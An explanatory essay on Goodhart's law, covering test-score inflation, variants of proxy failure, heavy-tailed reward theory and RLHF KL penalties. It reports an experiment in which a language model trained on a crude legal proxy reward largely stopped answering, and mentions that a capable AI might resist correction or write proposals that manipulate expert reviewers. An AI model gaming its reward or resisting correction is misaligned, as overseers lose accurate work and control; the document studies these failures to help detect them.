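Texas children's NAEP scores rose, and in fourth-grade maths they rose by much more than the national average. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the children became worse readers. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how Klein and colleagues seemed to contradict another RAND team, which had praised Texas's NAEP gains. Both teams could be right, because the same pressure can improve teaching and inflate scores. The gap between gains on the state test and gains on NAEP shows how far the state test overstates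 progress. Showing harm would require further evidence, such as worse results in subjects the state does not test.

### When the gap measures inflation

The difference between gains on two tests measures inflation only if both tests cover the same skills. Suppose 60% of a state test covers skills that are also on the national test, and 40% covers topics that only the state teaches. Pupils improve by 0.1 standard deviations on the shared skills and by 0.4 on the others. If the state score is a weighted average of these gains, it rises by 0.22 while the national score rises by 0.10, and the gap of 0.12 comes entirely from real learning.

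The gap can also be too small. If coaching in multiple-choice technique raises scores on both tests, subtracting one from the other hides it.

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, accepts that paired tests never match exactly. He lists the Kentucky and Texas studies and one by Jacob (2005) among those that found a divergence, and thinks many such results are hard to explain credibly without inflation. Klein and colleagues similarly ask how different reading and maths could be in Texas from the rest of the country. This argument is fair for a gap as large as the one in Texas, but less convincing for a gap of 0.05, which modest differences in content could produce. According to reardon and colleagues, the correlation between states' true trends on the two kinds of test is between 0.74 and 0.83, so the tests probably measure somewhat different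 things.

Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* that matching a test closely to the curriculum doesn't prevent score inflation either. In another Education Week (2008) piece, he notes that Kentucky's test was based on the state's own standards and still produced some of the most serious inflation on record. Coaching depends on a predictable test, and close alignment can make a test more predictable. Neal explains that test designers have trouble avoiding predictability because they need questions of known difficulty to compare one year's pupils with the next, so they often repeat 20% or more of the previous year's questions. A teacher who gets hold of an old paper can drill pupils on the answers.

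### How the scores rose

Surveys of teachers are a different kind of evidence. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) report in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Teachers could only estimate the causes, but their answers are persuasive because they had good reason to credit their own teaching.

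In Texas, score inflation also seems to have been greater where the pressure was greater. Klein and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers at low-performing schools, which typically had many poor and minority pupils, reported more test preparation than other teachers did. On NAEP, the reading gap between black and white fourth-graders was one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly since 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half that size and shrinking. Coaching concentrated in weaker schools would produce this pattern, but so could an easy state test on which strong pupils had already reached the top marks.

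The researchers also gave outside tests, including maths and science, to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual pupils, scores on the state and outside maths tests had a correlation of 0.46. Among school averages, that correlation was only 0.02, although the outside maths and science tests still had a correlation of 0.78 with each other. Coaching could explain this too. Averaging over a school removes most of the differences between individual pupils but leaves whatever boost the school gave all of them. If weaker schools gave bigger boosts, their average state scores would move closer to those of stronger schools. The researchers were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state.

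*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting analysis, blames score inflation on lax test security rather than high stakes. It argues that if high stakes were the cause, there should be more inflation in the grades closest to a high-stakes exam. The NAEP comparison cannot settle this for Texas, because teachers there gave the state test to their own pupils, while NAEP used outside administrators with no stake in the results. A state could distinguish between the two explanations by sending outside administrators to a random half of its schools and keeping the stakes the same everywhere.

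### Who sat the test

A change in who is tested can also distort the unrewarded measure. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores improved between 1994 and 1998, but exclusions from NAEP had risen from 4% to 10% of pupils, according to a critical account of the state's reforms published by the Hoover Institution. If the extra 6% would have scored one standard deviation below average, leaving them out would raise the average by about 0.07 standard deviations, half the size of the NAEP reading gain in Texas.

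Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a federally funded researcher checked this by comparing the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test. The researcher concluded that the improvement was as large as officials had first reported. So Kentucky's early state gains may have been inflated, but its pupils do seem to have become better readers a few years later.

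Klein and colleagues warn that more exclusions of pupils with disabilities, more dropouts and more pupils repeating a grade may have inflated even the modest NAEP gains in Texas.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Researchers who train AI systems can make the same comparison for every response. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a deliberately crude proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They also logged a true reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but did not use it in training.

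After training, accuracy on 320 test questions had fallen from 50% to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped answering, and the share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. It was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 answers are too few to show whether its legal ability had changed.

The training logs suggest how this happened. The instructions put the answer at the end, and the software cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that point. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably hit the limit before giving the answer. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, since the proxy did not penalise that. The researchers have not yet tested the trained model with a higher limit,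 which would help distinguish these explanations.

One of the two main tools they used to detect the problem was a rolling correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over recent responses. A correlation near 1 means that responses that score well on the proxy also tend to be correct. It ended at −0.020, close enough to 0 that the proxy was no guide to correctness.

The correlation had been near zero for most of the training, so that reading shows that the proxy was a poor guide, but not that training had made it worse. A correlation also doesn't measure shifts in the average. If every response gained a point of proxy reward and lost a point of true reward, the correlation within each batch would stay the same.

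The other tool, the *regret gap*, does track averages:

regret gap = proxy gain − *α* × true gain

Here *α* is the amount the proxy reward changed per unit of change in the true reward during the first tenth of training. Suppose *α* is 2, and by the end of training the proxy reward has gained 1.5 and the true reward 0.2. The true gain accounts for 0.4 of the proxy gain (2 × 0.2), which leaves a regret gap of 1.1. The actual regret gap at the end of training was 1.097.

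This calibration assumes that the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, which they probably didn't in this experiment. The first tenth of training lasted about 48 steps, and between steps 15 and 45 accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. If the true reward falls during calibration, *α* can become negative, and the formula will then treat further falls as normal.

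Both tools also depend on a true reward that barely reflects refusals to answer. Before training, the model got 50% of the test questions right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it got 7.2% right and about 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points while the average true reward fell by less than 0.07, so counting the answers revealed much more than either tool did.

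A third tool was meant to score how much a response looked like a lawyer's work, but it failed outright because its score depended almost entirely on length. The proxy also rewarded length, so the score rose almost to its maximum while the model became useless. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic has to be independent of the proxy it monitors. Their experiment used one model, one set of proxy weights and one random seed, so the size of the collapse may differ in other cases.

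### A causal chain for profit margin

Even a large gap between a metric and its goal doesn't show how the metric caused a particular harm. For that, an investigator needs a chain of causes, with evidence for each link. Suppose a firm sets its factory managers a target for profit margin, and two years later its machines start to break down more often. The suspected chain is:

margin target → less maintenance → worn machines → breakdowns

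| Link | Evidence for it | Rival explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The target led managers to cut maintenance | Spending fell soon after the target began, and fell most where bonuses were largest | A recession cut every budget, including at factories with no target |
| The cuts left machines worn | Inspectors found more worn parts where spending fell most | Managers found a cheaper contractor who did the same work |
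| Worn machines broke down | They failed more often than well-kept machines of the same age | The worn machines had a heavier workload |

An investigator who is 80% sure of each link in a three-link chain, given the links before it, should be only about 51% sure of the whole chain. Evidence for the middle link is often the hardest to get, because a firm that has cut maintenance may have cut inspections too.

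An investigator can also show that the metric led to breakdowns overall without being able to explain any single one. Suppose 15 of 100 neglected machines fail in one year, compared with 5 of 100 similar machines that were properly maintained. Neglect then accounts for about 10 of the 15 failures, but the investigator cannot tell which 10 unless the repair records show which parts gave way.

### Seeing the goal without the metric

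Tracing a harm to the metric requires some way to check the goal independently, and people use proxies because such a check is hard to get. Sahoo and Shenk had the correct answer to every question they used. A developer with those answers could reward correctness directly, and the researchers recommend adding it to the reward.

Where measuring the goal for everyone is too expensive, measuring it carefully in a sample may be affordable. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in each state for a given grade and subject, while state tests cover nearly everyone. Small samples give noisier results. Even if NAEP picked those pupils completely at random, the change between two tests would have a standard error of about 0.034 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.05 in one state could easily be chance. reardon and colleagues could estimate the average gap by pooling hundreds of trends, but they calculate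 that more than half of the variation in measured NAEP trends is error. NAEP also publishes no scores for individual schools, so it can show that a state's results are inflated but not which schools inflated them.

The sample results must also carry no reward. If a state began paying schools for their NAEP results, teachers would prepare pupils for NAEP. Neal therefore proposes a low-stakes test to measure what pupils know and a separate, less predictable one to judge their teachers.

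## In what ways do proxy and goal come apart?

The remedy for a harm traced to a metric depends on why the metric stopped tracking the goal. A firm that hired a contractor whose good record was luck needs to look at longer records, while a help desk whose staff close unsolved cases needs an audit. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. They apply the law to any collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal under optimisation, whether or not the goal itself gets worse.

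### Luck, unfamiliar territory, wrong causes and other people

The *regressional* variant occurs whenever someone selects on a noisy proxy. Out of 1,000 support contractors, the one with the best resolution time is probably good at the work, but probably also had an easy year. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact metric.

In the *extremal* variant, selection moves the proxy to values where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was more complicated than it looked. At the repair desk with 15-minute jobs, the average wait is 15 minutes at 50% utilisation and 60 minutes at 80%. A straight line through those two points predicts a wait of about 83 minutes at 95%, but the queue formula gives 285. In other cases, a different process takes over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge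 that reads too low once the wind is stronger than it can withstand. A hospital that has used up its spare beds and overtime may be another.

The *causal* variant occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, instead of just selecting on it. For example, a firm's profit margin may track its prospects because good products improve both. An owner who raises the margin by cutting research hasn't improved the products, so there is no reason to expect better prospects.

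Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places to intervene, and each has a counterpart at a help desk:

- **A shared cause.** Experienced staff close cases faster and also fix problems more thoroughly. If the firm trains everyone to the same high standard, customers benefit, but the remaining differences in resolution time come mostly from who got the easy cases. The metric no longer shows who is good at the job.
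- **A step between goal and metric.** Staff normally close a case because they have solved it. If software starts to close every case after an hour, resolution time no longer depends on whether anyone solved anything.
- **The metric itself.** Somebody types in a false time.

The causal variant can occur even when everyone understands the system. For example, a developer can have a perfect model of the wind and still invalidate it by building enough windmills to slow the wind down.

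A proxy is safest to push when it is a bottleneck, meaning that the available actions affect the goal only through it. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with a Soviet factory judged by how many nails it makes. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to install, because machines affect the factory's value only through that number, but it is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, which also affects the size of each nail.

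The *adversarial* variant involves other people with goals of their own. The Hanoi rat-tail bounty and the Phoenix clerks who changed veterans' desired dates are both examples. In both cases, the people in charge had created the incentive, but an adversary can exploit a proxy without one. If a vendor knows that a firm will buy whichever help-desk software closes cases fastest, it can attach its most restrictive contract to its fastest product, and the firm will accept that contract when it buys the software.

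The variants overlap considerably. Adversaries usually cause failures through the other three, by exploiting noise, pushing the metric outside its familiar range or changing what causes it. The same mistaken belief about causes can also produce different variants, depending on how people act on it. An investor who buys firms with high margins, believing that high margins make firms healthy, risks a regressional or extremal failure, while a manager with the same belief who cuts costs to raise margins risks a causal one.

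### The best of 1,000

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

proxy = goal + noise

where goal and noise are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a contractor's proxy score is 4, its expected goal is 2. The goal and the noise have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each must account for half of it.

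| Contractors compared | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The winner is always about half as good as it looks. As the list gets longer, this gap widens, but the winner also gets better, so the firm should still look at as many contractors as it can. If the firm could have measured the goal directly, its pick from 1,000 contractors would have scored 3.2 instead of 2.3. *Constructing Goodhart* reaches the same conclusion for noise that is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, and argues that something else is needed to cause harm.

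With other amounts of noise, the expected goal is the proxy score multiplied by Var(goal) ÷ (Var(goal) + Var(noise)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the noise has four times the goal's variance, a contractor's expected goal is only a fifth of its proxy score, but it still rises as the score rises.

When people pick the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because they are more likely to pick an option whose estimate is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper. They propose shrinking each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and shrinking the noisier ones more.

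Shrinking can change which option ranks first. Suppose contractor A scores 4 on a short record with a noise variance of 1, and contractor B scores 3 on a long record with a noise variance of 0.25. A's expected goal is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, while B's is 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4, so the firm should hire B. If every contractor's score is equally noisy, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged and only corrects the firm's expectations.

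The proxy also becomes less informative among the highest scorers. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 across all contractors, about 0.30 among the top 1% and about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. A manager who checked only the top contractors might conclude that the proxy had failed, even though the manager had used it to find them.

### What changes when large errors are common

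Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average are also at least 5 above. A high total is therefore most likely to come from a fairly good contractor with fairly good luck, so the goal keeps rising as the proxy rises.

Very large values are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. If a score is the sum of goal and noise, and both are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one of them. If they have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the main source. The goal then still averages half the score, but any one top scorer is probably either excellent or merely lucky. If the noise has the heavier tail, a very high score nearly always comes mostly from noise.

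To see how quickly this happens, suppose the goal still follows a standard normal distribution, but the noise follows a Student *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution. This noise has a variance of 3, so the fair comparison is with normal noise of the same variance.

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal noise | Expected goal, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
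| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed noise, the goal has a turning point at a score between 3 and 4. Below that, the proxy with heavy-tailed noise is the better guide of the two, because most of its errors are small and a few huge ones account for much of the variance. Someone who compared the proxies only at ordinary scores would therefore choose the wrong one for hard selection. About one option in 900 scores above 10, so a firm that picked the best of several thousand contractors would usually end up well past the turning point.

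*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that later grew into a research paper, states the general result. The expected goal falls back to its ordinary average as the required score rises without limit, provided that:

- the goal and the noise are independent;
- the goal has a finite average;
- the noise is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. If two independent draws from such a distribution add up to something very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large by itself;
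- extreme values of the goal are much rarer than equally extreme values of the noise. Formally, for some *p* > 1, the ratio *t*^*p* × P(goal > *t*) ÷ P(noise > *t*) shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the formal version. The proof rests mainly on the fact that a heavy tail is almost flat far from the distribution's centre. In the *t*-distribution above, the noise is only about 3% more likely to exceed 99 than to exceed 100. To score above 100, a contractor with a goal of 1 needs noise above 99 and a contractor with a goal of 0 needs noise above 100, so the better contractor has almost no advantage. With standard normal noise and a required score of 5, the contractor with a goal of 1 would be about 110 times as likely as the other to reach it.

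Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse, in which the expected value of the goal rises without limit as optimisation increases. This holds if the noise is independent of the goal, the noise's tail falls off faster than any exponential (as a normal distribution's does), and the goal has no upper limit. Whether to optimise cautiously or as hard as possible can therefore depend on the tail of the noise.

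"Catastrophic" here means only that extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. If the goal and the noise are independent, selecting for a high score can't push the expected goal value below its average. A firm that chose contractors this way would do no worse on average than by drawing lots, but it would waste its effort and miss the gains available at moderate scores.

### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

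The paper by Kwa and colleagues is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers first train a reward model on people's judgements of responses, then train the language model to score highly on it. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

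objective = average reward − *β* × KL divergence

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. For each possible response, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities.

The penalty can be tiny if the model changes only a tiny share of its responses, yet with a heavy-tailed reward, that change may be enough to raise the average reward substantially. Suppose the starting model has a 1 ÷ *t*³ chance of getting a reward above *t*, and a new model raises that chance to 10 ÷ *t* but otherwise behaves as before. Because each of these responses earns at least *t*, the change adds at least about 10 to the average reward, however large *t* is.

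| | *t* = 1,000 | *t* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with a reward above *t* | 1% | 0.001% |
| KL divergence, heavy tail | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| KL divergence, exponential tail | about 10 | about 10 |

At the larger value of *t*, the model gets the same extra reward with about one five-hundredth of the penalty. It is hardly any more useful, since 99.999% of its responses are as good or bad as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With an exponential tail, such high rewards are so rare under the starting model that making them more likely incurs too large a KL penalty. For any light-tailed reward, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

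This proves that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might allow real improvement. They worry more about holding the divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do. Once the reward is large, the model can gain more by making rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

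Developers can prevent this by limiting the reward or making its tail light, but that may create a new discrepancy between the reward and the goal. The paper's example is a share-trading system whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its developers cap the reward, the system has no incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

Another possibility is to replace the KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 would be 11.5 at *t* = 1,000 and 18.4 at *t* = 1,000,000, so the penalty would be larger for the more extreme exploit instead of smaller. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the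 reward finite, and in their experiments it kept the proxy closer to the true reward than the KL penalty did. They constructed the heavy-tailed rewards in some of these experiments, so the results don't show how often developers need this remedy. A finite proxy reward also doesn't guarantee that the goal has improved.

### Useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. Among the options with the highest proxy scores, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to about zero in the weak version and becomes negative in the strong version.

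The weak version is easiest to see when the goal has a maximum. Suppose the goal is the share of problems a contractor solves, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2. Raising the required score at first selects better contractors. Once the required score is above 1, raising it further leaves the average share of problems solved by the selected contractors at about 0.81.

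It stops there because of a property of the exponential distribution. Raising the required score by 0.1 makes any contractor about 39% less likely to pass, whether that contractor solves 20% of problems or 90%. The mix of contractors who pass therefore stays the same, so stricter selection doesn't benefit the firm or harm its customers.

The strong version appears when the discrepancy follows a power law, such as 1 ÷ *t*³, with a heavier tail than the goal's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for such cases. Selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive, where *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. This threshold is nearly half the options at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

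These limits are surprising because most people would call 0.9 an excellent correlation, but they depend entirely on the tail. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.99, the correlation among the selected options stays substantial until the firm keeps only about one option in 50 billion, and even then the expected value of the goal keeps rising with further selection. A manager who knows the correlation but not the tail can't tell which limit applies.

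Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* version, in which the correlation among the top options falls towards zero but the goal still goes to its maximum. The contractors with normal noise are an example. The paper defines the weak version as the case where the goal stays below its maximum in the limit, and the strong version as the case where it falls to its minimum.

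The two papers can therefore give the same case different names. When the noise is independent and heavy-tailed, the goal rises and then falls back to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong, because the last part of the optimisation did harm. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions it is weak, because the goal is still above its minimum. Under either name, the fall matters to a manager deciding whether to push the proxy further.

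### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often hard to believe. In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reviewer calls this assumption implausible for most applications. Proxies worry people because they behave differently in different circumstances, and independent noise cannot represent this. For example, an expert can usually judge the quality of a research proposal by reading it, but if a very capable AI system wrote the proposal to manipulate the reader, the expert's rating might have nothing to do with its quality.

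The essay acknowledges that the assumption fails in practice, because more ambitious plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. It adds that this dependence could sometimes help, because some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

Dependence between the noise and the goal can do more damage than a heavy tail. Suppose the contractors' goal values follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy measures them perfectly except for contractors with values between −2 and −1, whose chaotic records add normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. No score is biased, and no tail is heavy. Contractors who score above 2 have an average goal value of about 1.6, so selecting them works well. But those who score above 5 have an average of about −1.3, which is worse than picking at random. Hardly any contractor has a goal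 value that high, so almost everyone who scores above 5 is a poor contractor whose score was raised by noise.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which only contractors with goal values between −1 and 1 have noisy scores. They state that the expected goal value tends to 0 as the required score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because among the contractors with noisy scores, those near 1 need the least noise to reach the required score. Either result supports their point that the goal can stop improving even when tails are light and scores are unbiased.

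El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the discrepancy between proxy and goal averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is most negative. As the required proxy score rises, the expected value of the goal falls without limit, because selecting for very high scores favors the options with the heaviest-tailed errors, which here are the worst ones.

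Majka and El-Mhamdi's 2025 paper tries to go beyond independence in a more systematic way. They first let goal and discrepancy be jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. When the required score *m* is large, the expected goal is approximately:

expected goal ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives half the required score, as before. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the expected goal is 0.67*m* with no covariance, 0.61*m* with a covariance of 0.4 and 0.86*m* with a covariance of −0.4. Negative covariance raises the expected goal because a contractor with a high goal value tends to have a discrepancy that lowers its score, so a contractor must be even better to reach the required score.

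They conclude that with light tails, dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect, provided the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Without that condition, the multiplier can be negative. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. But that proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so nobody would choose it. The assumption of joint normality is a more serious limitation, because it makes the average relationship between proxy and goal the same straight line at every score. This excludes the proxies the reviewer was worried about, which work at ordinary values and fail at extreme ones. The contractors with chaotic records also have light tails, but their scores and goals are not jointly normal.

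Their other case has a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The goal averages 1 and has a minimum of zero. In one version, it falls to about 0.01 when the required score is 100, and it keeps falling towards zero as the required score rises. With a somewhat lighter tail, it falls to about 0.0001 at the same score. The lighter tail is worse here, whereas heavier tails are worse when the noise is independent, so judging a proxy by its tail alone would be a mistake.

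The 2025 results therefore only partly answer the objection. They show that the form of the dependence can matter as much as the tail, but they cover only two distributions, one of which the researchers built to produce the effect. The case of heavy-tailed goals with dependent discrepancies remains unsolved. To learn which kind of dependence its own metric has, a firm would still have to measure the goal carefully for some of its highest scorers.

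### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on Llama's text. In Starling's scores on random text, one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but another standard test was consistent with a light one. The researchers give more weight to the results on Llama's text because developers start from a trained language model rather than one that writes at random.

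Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the team also used an automated search to find sequences that Starling scored very highly. Even the best of these would do little to help a model exploit the reward. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. In the invented heavy-tailed example, a divergence of 0.15 was enough to raise the average by 10.

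This is good evidence that these two models did not have the kind of tail that defeats the KL penalty, but other models might. Both models are small by current standards, and there are more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, so a better search might find much higher scores. The researchers also measured only the reward, because they couldn't measure its error without knowing the true quality of each response. A light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, a light-tailed error. The reward is the sum of true quality and error, so if the error were heavy-tailed, true quality would have to cancel it almost exactly.

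If the error were light-tailed and independent of quality, optimising the reward harder should keep improving the responses. Yet experiments with small reward models have found overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on quality, perhaps because responses that exploit the reward model tend to have features people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. If their preferred explanation is right, the independence assumption fails in the systems the theorems were meant to describe.

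### Do these results justify a limit on AI?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the results on tails to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective. The model can't represent every possible solution, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution available.
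2. The objective itself is only a proxy for what the developers want, because nobody can write human preferences down completely.
3. Nobody can measure the tail of the resulting discrepancy. It can grow in any of the many ways that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so it is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's tail. The strong version of Goodhart's law is therefore "a plausible default".
4. Nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and a capable system past that point might resist correction. Developers should therefore stop training early or restrict the size of the model.

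The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is much weaker. An unknown tail might be heavy or light, and the only measurements described here found mostly light ones. The number of ways the discrepancy can grow doesn't determine which it is either. If many small discrepancies are independent, their sum tends towards a normal distribution, which has a light tail. For the total to have a heavy tail, at least one of them must have one, or many of them must grow together. An AI system that searches for high scores might well increase many of them at once, but they would then be dependent, so theorems about independent noise don't support this argument.

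Maier and colleagues also write that avoiding the strong version requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal. That condition is stricter than the results they cite require. For example, normally distributed noise with four times the goal's variance produces extreme values far more often than the goal does, yet the goal's expected value still rises with the proxy. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions.

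The fourth step is difficult in practice because, without knowing where the turning point is, nobody can tell whether a limit falls before or after it, or how much benefit the limit prevents. A limit may still be sensible if going too far would be irreversible, since stopping too early leaves the option of continuing later. But that reason depends on how bad and how permanent the harm could be, and it would apply even if the strong version were fairly unlikely.

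*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a different argument for a limit, one that doesn't depend on tails and puts the limit on the system's capabilities. In its model, developers can convey only so much information about what they want. Unless they convey an astronomical amount, a sufficiently capable system that maximises the resulting proxy causes a catastrophe. But for any amount of information, some proxy exists with which a sufficiently constrained system does better than the present state of affairs. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It shows that some proxy has a useful middle range, but not that a developer's actual proxy does.

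*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that Manheim and Garrabrant's variants do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always leads to worse results on the goal, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The paper recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. A firm that intends to hire the best of 1,000 contractors should therefore check how well the few highest scorers solve customers' problems, because the correlation between score and performance across all 1,000 may be a poor guide to those few.

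## What happens to the things a metric leaves out?

Even a perfectly accurate metric can do harm if it leaves out part of what the goal depends on. The time, money or attention that goes into the measured part often comes from the parts nobody measures.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. For example, a school can pay teachers for their pupils' test results, but it cannot easily measure how much curiosity the teachers inspire.

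Suppose a help desk technician willingly works eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between closing cases and making sure the repairs last. The firm asks her to spend four hours on each, and she does. It then adds a small bonus for every closed case. Moving an hour from making repairs last to closing cases takes no extra effort and earns her money, so she moves all four. If a repair that doesn't last is worth nothing to the customer, the firm is now paying more for work that has no value.

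Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is this important, the best bonus is zero, however accurately the firm can count closed cases. The proof assumes, as this example does, that the personal cost of her work depends only on her total hours, so that apart from the bonus she prefers neither task to the other. Their more general formula drops this assumption. If we ignore the risk that the worker bears when her pay varies, it amounts to:

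best bonus = value of one more unit of measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

If one more closed case is worth $10 to the firm but displaces careful work worth $6, the best bonus per case is $4. If closing more cases instead teaches the technician which repairs last, so that each closed case adds careful work worth $3, the best bonus is $13. A bonus therefore draws effort away from an unmeasured task only when the two tasks compete.

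Some ordinary contracts fit this theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial buyers, who are better able to specify and check the quality of the work, often do. Similarly, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant because they profit from its future, but a manager on a large sales bonus might neglect it. These comparisons are suggestive, though homes differ from offices, and franchisees from managers, in many other ways.

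The theory also suggests a remedy that requires no new measurements. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job with a strong bonus and the rest in another with a fixed wage. A help desk could pay one team for each password it resets and give the difficult cases to another team on a fixed wage.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, extend the problem to any number of features. Their model describes an AI system, but it applies equally well to an organisation. It has four parts:

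- The state of the world is a list of features, and the goal improves when any of them rises.
- All the features share a limited resource, so having more of any one of them always uses some of it up.
- Each feature has a lower bound, or floor.
- The proxy rises with the features it counts and ignores the rest, which are the unmentioned features.

If the system settles at the highest possible proxy score, every unmentioned feature ends up at its floor. The proof is short:

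1. Suppose the score is as high as possible but some unmentioned feature is still above its floor.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, and some of the resource becomes free.
3. Spend the freed resource on a feature the proxy counts. The proxy rises.
4. The score was therefore not as high as possible, which contradicts the first step.

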